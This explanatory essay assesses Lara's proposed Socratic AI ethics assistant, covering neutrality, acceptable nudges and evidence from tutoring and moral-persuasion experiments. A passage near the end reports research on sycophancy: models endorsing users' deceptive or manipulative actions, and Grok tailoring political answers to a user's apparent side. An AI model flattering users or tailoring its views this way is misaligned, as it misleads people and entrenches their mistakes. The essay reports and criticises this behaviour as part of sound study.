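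Lara gives no examples, but Schaefer and Savulescu describe someone who believes that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that a favourite politician is slightly corrupt, and that she should not be punished. These beliefs are inconsistent, so the person has to give one up. They also think better information could help settle many disputes about racism and sexism, because those disputes concern how common and harmful racism and sexism are.

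Schaefer and Savulescu's hardest case is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery but is too fond of him to do it. A more consistent Huck might have turned Jim in. They answer, plausibly, that better information and more empathy would weaken Huck's belief in slavery. They add that even if people are as likely to drop the right belief as the wrong one, they at least stop holding beliefs that cannot all be true. But Jim is safe while Huck is inconsistent, and would have an even chance of being turned in if Huck resolved the inconsistency at random.

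Lara's reply therefore works against moral views that depend on confusion or false beliefs, but not against a well-informed egoist who consistently holds that only his own interests matter.

### Are the standards neutral?

Lara has another way to exclude the egoist, which is to require that moral values be justifiable from an impersonal point of view that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. He thinks this requirement is compatible with neutrality because he treats it as part of what makes a value moral. But the egoist disputes that moral values must meet it, and so might someone who thinks that loyalty to family is basic and needs no impartial justification.

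The word "everyone" also needs interpretation. If it includes chickens, Flora has a strong reason not to order factory-farmed chicken, but if it includes only humans, the chicken's interests don't count. A designer who chose either meaning would be answering much of the question that the assistant was supposed to leave to Flora.

The earlier paper contains a less obvious bias. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to warn users when their judgements do not all fit under one "ultimate value criterion". Their example is someone who justifies one action by the happiness of all and another by respect for a person, regardless of the effect on everyone's happiness. The assistant would ask the user for a further criterion to reconcile the two.

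A utilitarian could supply a single criterion at once, but a moral pluralist could not, because pluralists such as the philosopher W. D. Ross hold that there are several basic duties and no master principle that ranks them. Someone can think without contradiction that happiness and respect both matter and that people must use judgement when they conflict. The assistant would be treating a serious moral theory as a mistake in logic. In 2021 Lara accepted that several irreconcilable moral positions can be reasonable, but this is pluralism between people, and the demand for one criterion rules out pluralism within a single person's views. He could fix this by having the assistant ask how Flora weighs her values without insisting that they share a source.

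In a footnote, Lara also suggests that SocrAI should learn from the Stoics to show users when their mistakes come from an "excessively materialistic and self-centred outlook". Logic and evidence don't determine how much self-concern is excessive.

Schaefer and Savulescu are more open about the problem. They define bias as being influenced by morally irrelevant factors, and admit that deciding what is irrelevant requires some moral assumptions. People disagree, for instance, about whether it is biased to put one's compatriots first. Schaefer and Savulescu also offer a more neutral definition, on which people are biased only if they are influenced by something they themselves consider irrelevant, but a convinced racist would then not count as biased. Lara faces the same choice. His assistant would be much less partisan than a robot built to promote Rawls's principles, but it must take some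 moral positions to exclude the egoist and the racist.

### Several mentors, and designers' choices

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think neutrality is the wrong goal. They point out that Socrates had opinions and was "not a neutral librarian". They propose several "AI mentors", such as a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, each trained in a different tradition. The mentors would argue with one another and with the user. For example, Flora might hear a Stoic and a Buddhist disagree about her lunch and then have to answer both.

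Someone would still have to choose the traditions, so the problem of neutrality would remain. But the mentors' commitments would be explicit. Flora would know that she was hearing a Stoic and could discount the advice accordingly. It would be harder for her to notice that an apparently neutral assistant was pressing her to find one ultimate principle. She would have more to think about, but Volkman and Gabriels accept this drawback, saying that philosophers are supposed to make things harder.

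They also partly defend minimal neutrality. Clearer and better-informed thinking can help people whose values are roughly sound, even if it does little for people who start with terrible ones. Their criticism of consistency is less convincing. They observe that killing in self-defence breaks the rule against killing, but a consistent person can hold a rule with an exception.

O'Neill and colleagues have a better reason to doubt that consistency always helps. People may be able to keep their standards high because they are free to fall short of them. If software points out every lapse, some people will lower their standards instead of improving their conduct. Flora could remove the contradiction in her views either by giving up meat or by deciding that killing the dog would be fine. A neutral assistant has no grounds for preferring one solution to the other.

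O'Neill and colleagues also argue that no ethics assistant can be free of its designers' values. It has to present information in some order and format, and both affect how people reason. In the illustration, the assistant compared the cow with a dog. If it had asked about Flora's grandmother, who has lovingly cooked her a chicken in O'Neill and colleagues' example, Flora might have reached a different conclusion. Both questions are fair, and no rule of logic determines which should come first. Users would find this influence hard to detect because they would not see the questions the assistant didn't ask.

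### Which nudges could it use?

Lara returned to nudges in 2024, when he and Rodríguez-López asked whether a Socratic assistant could use any without manipulating people. They divide nudges into three types. The examples in the table are uses they consider for SocrAI.

| Type of nudge | Possible use in SocrAI | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers a mental shortcut to steer behaviour | Framing questions so that users drift towards doubt | No |
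| Uses an automatic reaction to make people stop and think | Reminding users of an earlier statement that contradicts their present one | Yes |
| Provides information, a reminder or a pause | Showing a traffic light that indicates whether conditions are good for deliberating | Yes |

Their concern with nudges of the first type is manipulation, not the mere fact that these bypass reflection. Someone who always takes the nearest food in a cafeteria is equally autonomous whether the fruit is there by chance or by design. To avoid manipulation, a nudge must not impose aims foreign to the user, an attentive user must be able to see its purpose, and it must be easy to resist. Framing a question to produce doubt fails this test because most users would notice the effect too late, if at all. They also reject virtual reality that overwhelms users with emotion, but would allow virtual reality for cognitive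 empathy.

They also allow some nudges that strengthen motivation, such as reminders of past commitments, reports on the user's progress and comparisons with other users. How easy these are to resist depends on the person, so they want the assistant's designers to take the user's psychology into account. But they would have the assistant share comparisons only when these favoured the user, which is hard to reconcile with their own conditions because it would give the user a false picture of how well they were doing.

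To remind users of their past statements, the assistant must also keep a record of what they believe and how they have behaved. O'Neill and colleagues warn that employers, landlords, spouses and security services would be interested in such data. Flora might be less frank about her views if she thought her landlord could read them.

Lara and Rodríguez-López think SocrAI already meets the condition about foreign aims because it is designed to be neutral. They apply the same standard to Klincewicz's Stoic robot, which Lara had accepted in 2021, and reject it because Stoicism is one particular view of the good life. But the demand for a single ultimate criterion is also a particular view, so a reminder pressing Flora to satisfy it would not be neutral by their standard either.

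## Would it teach people better than a human Socrates?

To answer the question in his title, Lara compares SocrAI with a human teacher who uses the same method. This teacher speaks well, has training in philosophy, stays neutral and can consult the same databases. He compares the two on teaching skill, neutrality and ability to motivate, and concludes that the machine would do better, but only if machines improve at conversation, people can get access to them, and designers take certain precautions.

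No study seems to have compared people taught by a Socratic chatbot with people taught by a human Socratic teacher. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of AI tutoring, chatbots that question people about politics, and how people respond to moral advice from machines.

### Speed, cost and experience

Lara expected SocrAI to process information faster than a human teacher and never to tire. But he conceded that the machines of 2021 were poor at conversation. They missed nuances and anything left unsaid, which made dialogue slow and sometimes useless. He cited a contest in which Project Debater replied slowly to a champion human debater. He also thought SocrAI would at first cost too much for many people. He expected the price to fall, as it had for mobile phones, and suggested public subsidies.

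Both obstacles have largely disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 150 million for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Participants in its experiment discussed moral problems aloud with a chatbot. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) made a Socratic questioner by writing instructions for an open-source language model. Few people could afford a human philosopher available at any hour.

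The machine's advantage in handling information is less consistent. Li and colleagues' chatbot could not search the web, so it told people who wanted facts to look them up, and it could not have told Flora where her chicken came from. But this was a limit of the research platform, and ordinary commercial chatbots can search.

Lara's comparison also leaves out some of what a human teacher can offer. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that a good mentor can share moral experience and knows when to step back. They were criticising Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, and suggested that a Socratic assistant might be "a better fit" for someone trying to become virtuous. But SocrAI would have no moral experience either, and its constant availability, which Lara counts in its favour, would make it easy for users to keep depending on it.

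Group discussion may be another advantage of human teaching. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* describes seven professionals who discussed a dilemma about using AI to detect fraud and terrorism. By reflecting together, they came to a finer understanding of virtues such as honesty and justice. Seven people are too few to prove much, but Lara accepts that users would hardly bond with a machine in this way.

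### Learning that outlasts the AI

Lara wants people to reason better without the assistant, and the clearest evidence on this kind of learning comes from mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students at a school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

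During practice, one group of classes had only notes and textbooks. A second group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. A third had GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints but not the answer. The table adds each tutor's estimated effects to the average score of the students without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
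|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base (gives answers) | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor (gives hints) | 65% | 32% |

Students who had used GPT Base scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had never had an AI. Bastani and colleagues think they had used it as a crutch, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" The GPT Base students did not realise they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students believed they had done better in the exam, although they had not.

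These results support Lara's objection to advisors and go further than his argument did, since the GPT Base students ended up worse than the comparison group rather than just failing to do better. However, the comparison group had spent the same time solving problems for themselves, and people without a moral advisor may not spend that time on moral reasoning. Without an advisor, the diner might just go to the steakhouse next door, in which case using one would take away little practice.

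The results for GPT Tutor are less encouraging for SocrAI. Its hints prevented the harm, but they prepared students for the exam no better than a textbook did. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to every problem, and teachers had told it which mistakes to expect. SocrAI would have no such answer key, and nobody could use one to grade the conclusions people reached in a moral exam.

Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* reviews four randomized trials and concludes that generative AI tutors can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's hints improved by 17% and those who received no help improved by about 2%. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically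 significant. This comparison is close to Lara's, except that the human tutors wrote their hints in advance and could not respond to the learner.

### Chatbots that ask about moral and political questions

Li and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of something like SocrAI. They recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for low-income people), or police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

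The 1,173 participants in the final sample then held text discussions in 391 groups of three, without the chatbot. Li and colleagues scored each message on measures such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone produced no detectable gain. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed.

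This is good evidence that questions from a machine can improve how people argue a few minutes later. One weakness is that the same language model that questioned participants also scored their discussions, though Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and, for 108 messages, against human judgement. Another is that they did not test anyone again later. Most differences in participants' self-reported attitudes and understanding had already disappeared by the end of the discussion.

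Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, did follow people for longer, in two experiments with 5,000 participants. An AI asked them to set out the arguments for their views on issues such as abortion and gun regulation. As *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes, it did this without giving them any new information. People with extreme views became more moderate. They considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not improve. After a month the effects had only partly lasted, and their views on issues they had not discussed with the AI changed little.

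The last result is the most worrying for Lara, because he wants practice on one question to make people better at the next. Greater moderation is also a poor measure of success for a neutral assistant, since an extreme view can be right. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues add in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) that someone who moves towards the middle of a scale may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine.

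Smaller studies have looked at people's reasoning while the AI was still involved. Yan (2025) had 217 students discuss a dilemma about a self-driving car, and found that a supportive AI teammate led them to make more claims with evidence or qualifications. *Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 79 trainee teachers gave more reflective answers about social justice as an AI kept questioning them. None of these experiments measured whether people reasoned better about new moral problems weeks later, without the chatbot, so Lara's main claim about teaching remains untested.

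### Is a chatbot more neutral than a teacher?

Lara expects machines to be more neutral than people because they lack the biased emotions that humans evolved. His precautions are mostly about attachment. For example, SocrAI should not look like a person or an animal. These precautions would not affect the opinions that a language model picks up in training.

Researchers have since measured such opinions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) summarises work by Chiu and colleagues, who found that models have stable priorities among values, that these priorities differ from model to model, and that models favour particular ethical frameworks. Human teachers have leanings too, but theirs vary from teacher to teacher, whereas a single popular chatbot could pass on the same leanings to millions of people.

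Two experiments show that a chatbot's moral leanings can have lasting effects on its users' moral views. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One reasoned as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, who holds that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. Two weeks later, without their chatbot, people still leaned towards its outlook.

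Teng and colleagues told a chatbot to change people's ratings of how immoral certain acts were. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The 53 participants rated this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one that avoided moral topics. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the influence, but people can notice that a chatbot is persuading them and still like it just as much.

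The chatbots in both experiments had one-sided instructions, and a chatbot instructed to be neutral may do much better. Li and colleagues found that people who talked to a neutral chatbot changed their opinions about as much overall as everyone else, and in the same direction, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer them.

Lara did not discuss sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, a sycophantic AI made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still trusted it more than a non-sycophantic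 one and were more willing to use it again.

Sycophancy can also depend on who the user seems to be. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that when users who had been talking about abortion asked about gun control, the model Grok usually hedged at first. When they pressed for a straight answer, its reply tended to suit the side they had taken on abortion. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two AI models that scored the answers often disagreed.

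A sycophantic SocrAI would fail as a Socrates. When Flora said that dogs are companions, it might have praised the distinction and helped her order the beef instead of questioning it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed a prototype called CONSIDER partly to avoid sycophancy. One AI agent writes down a position opposed to the user's, and another then defends it, so that the opposing view does not gradually shift towards the user's wording. They have not yet tested whether CONSIDER helps people.

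### Trust and the persuasive power of reason

Neither SocrAI nor its human competitor would work directly on people's emotions, so Lara has to explain why their students would *act* differently. He appeals to the "persuasive power of reason". A convincing argument can produce a desire. If Flora becomes convinced that painlessly killing a cow is as bad as painlessly killing a dog, she may start to feel uneasy about beef. Lara thinks people are motivated more by arguments they have worked out for themselves, and more still by arguments they have had to debate with an expert.

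Lara gives SocrAI the advantage over a human teacher, partly because he expects virtual reality to make other people's perspectives more vivid, but mainly because he expects people to trust a machine more. They believe machines lack many human weaknesses, and they would find SocrAI more predictable than a person. The argument from predictability is weaker now, since language models can answer the same question differently each time. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also warn that even a carefully instructed model may misjudge a user's emotional state.

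Lara's appeal to trust is also in tension with his case against advisors, where he expected the same trust to make people cling to their values. He could reply that SocrAI's users would trust it only to supply facts and point out mistakes, and would still reach their own verdicts. But a user who trusts the program too much may drop a sound belief just because it asked a hard question. Asking SocrAI for its sources would help the user check a claim about farming, but would help less with a claim that two of the user's beliefs conflict.

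It is also doubtful that people trust machines more than humans on moral questions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted artificial moral advisors less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial advisor's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human advisor. These advisors gave verdicts, so people might object less to a program that only asked questions. But Lara needs evidence that people would trust such a program more than a person, and these results suggest the opposite.

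*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice affected their judgements whether or not an argument came with it. If advice works as well without an argument, the argument may not be what persuades people. Socratic questioning might work differently, because users have to produce the reasons themselves.

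Liu and colleagues doubt that advice would change people much in the direction they need. People tend to accept advice that fits their existing views and reject the rest, which would turn an advisor into "self-reinforcing cheerleading". People would also have no particular incentive to follow advice they didn't like. SocrAI partly answers the first problem, because a contradiction between two of one's own statements is harder to dismiss than a recommendation from outside, although Flora at first managed to dismiss hers.

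There is a little evidence that questioning affects behaviour. In Enríquez's second experiment, people with extreme views donated more across party lines after the Socratic dialogue. But this does not show that they had become better at acting on their own considered values, which is what Lara wants.

### Who would agree to be questioned?

Lara admits that SocrAI would often be unpleasant to use, because it would confuse people and lead them to give up beliefs. He hopes that the satisfactions of an examined life would compensate for this, but concedes that only people who already value such a life at least somewhat would take part. Users could also leave SocrAI more easily than Euthyphro left Socrates, because they could close the window without giving an excuse.

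The experiments reveal little about who would choose to use SocrAI. Li and colleagues paid their participants $20 an hour. The students with GPT Base were free to ask for explanations but mostly asked for answers. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the AI that flattered them. A company that wanted people to keep using SocrAI would therefore have reasons to make it less Socratic.

Some people might find a machine easier to talk to. Lara suggests it could suit those who are too shy, irritable or violent to work well with a human teacher. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research in which people were less afraid of being judged by chatbots than by other people. They also worry that users would come to prefer the chatbot to the harder work of disagreeing with a person, so they present CONSIDER as preparation for real conversations.

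The people who would benefit most may also differ from those who would volunteer. Enríquez found the largest effects among people who began with little confidence in their views, had little contact with supporters of the other party, and were easily swayed by cues from political elites. People with no doubts are less likely to change, and those who follow elites may also follow a chatbot, so they could become more moderate without becoming more autonomous.

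Building SocrAI is no longer the main difficulty. Lara led a project on the assistant from 2020 to 2023 with €45,000 of funding, according to the University of Granada's *Proyectos* page. Jon Rueda told Nautilus in January 2023, in *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?*, that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy*, Lara and Rodríguez-López (2024) wrote that assistants able to teach moral judgement were "not far off". Li and colleagues' chatbot and CONSIDER already do much of the questioning planned for SocrAI, but they lack its virtual reality and its monitoring of the user's condition.

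Such programs could reach more people if they were built into things people already use. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that city proceedings in Washington, D.C., used a platform with Socratic AI dialogue in July 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that social media sites could ask people a few questions before they post a comment. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues propose that general-purpose assistants could switch to structured discussion when a user raises a disputed moral issue. This would reach people who would never look for a Socratic program, but many of them would want an answer, which they could get from another chatbot.
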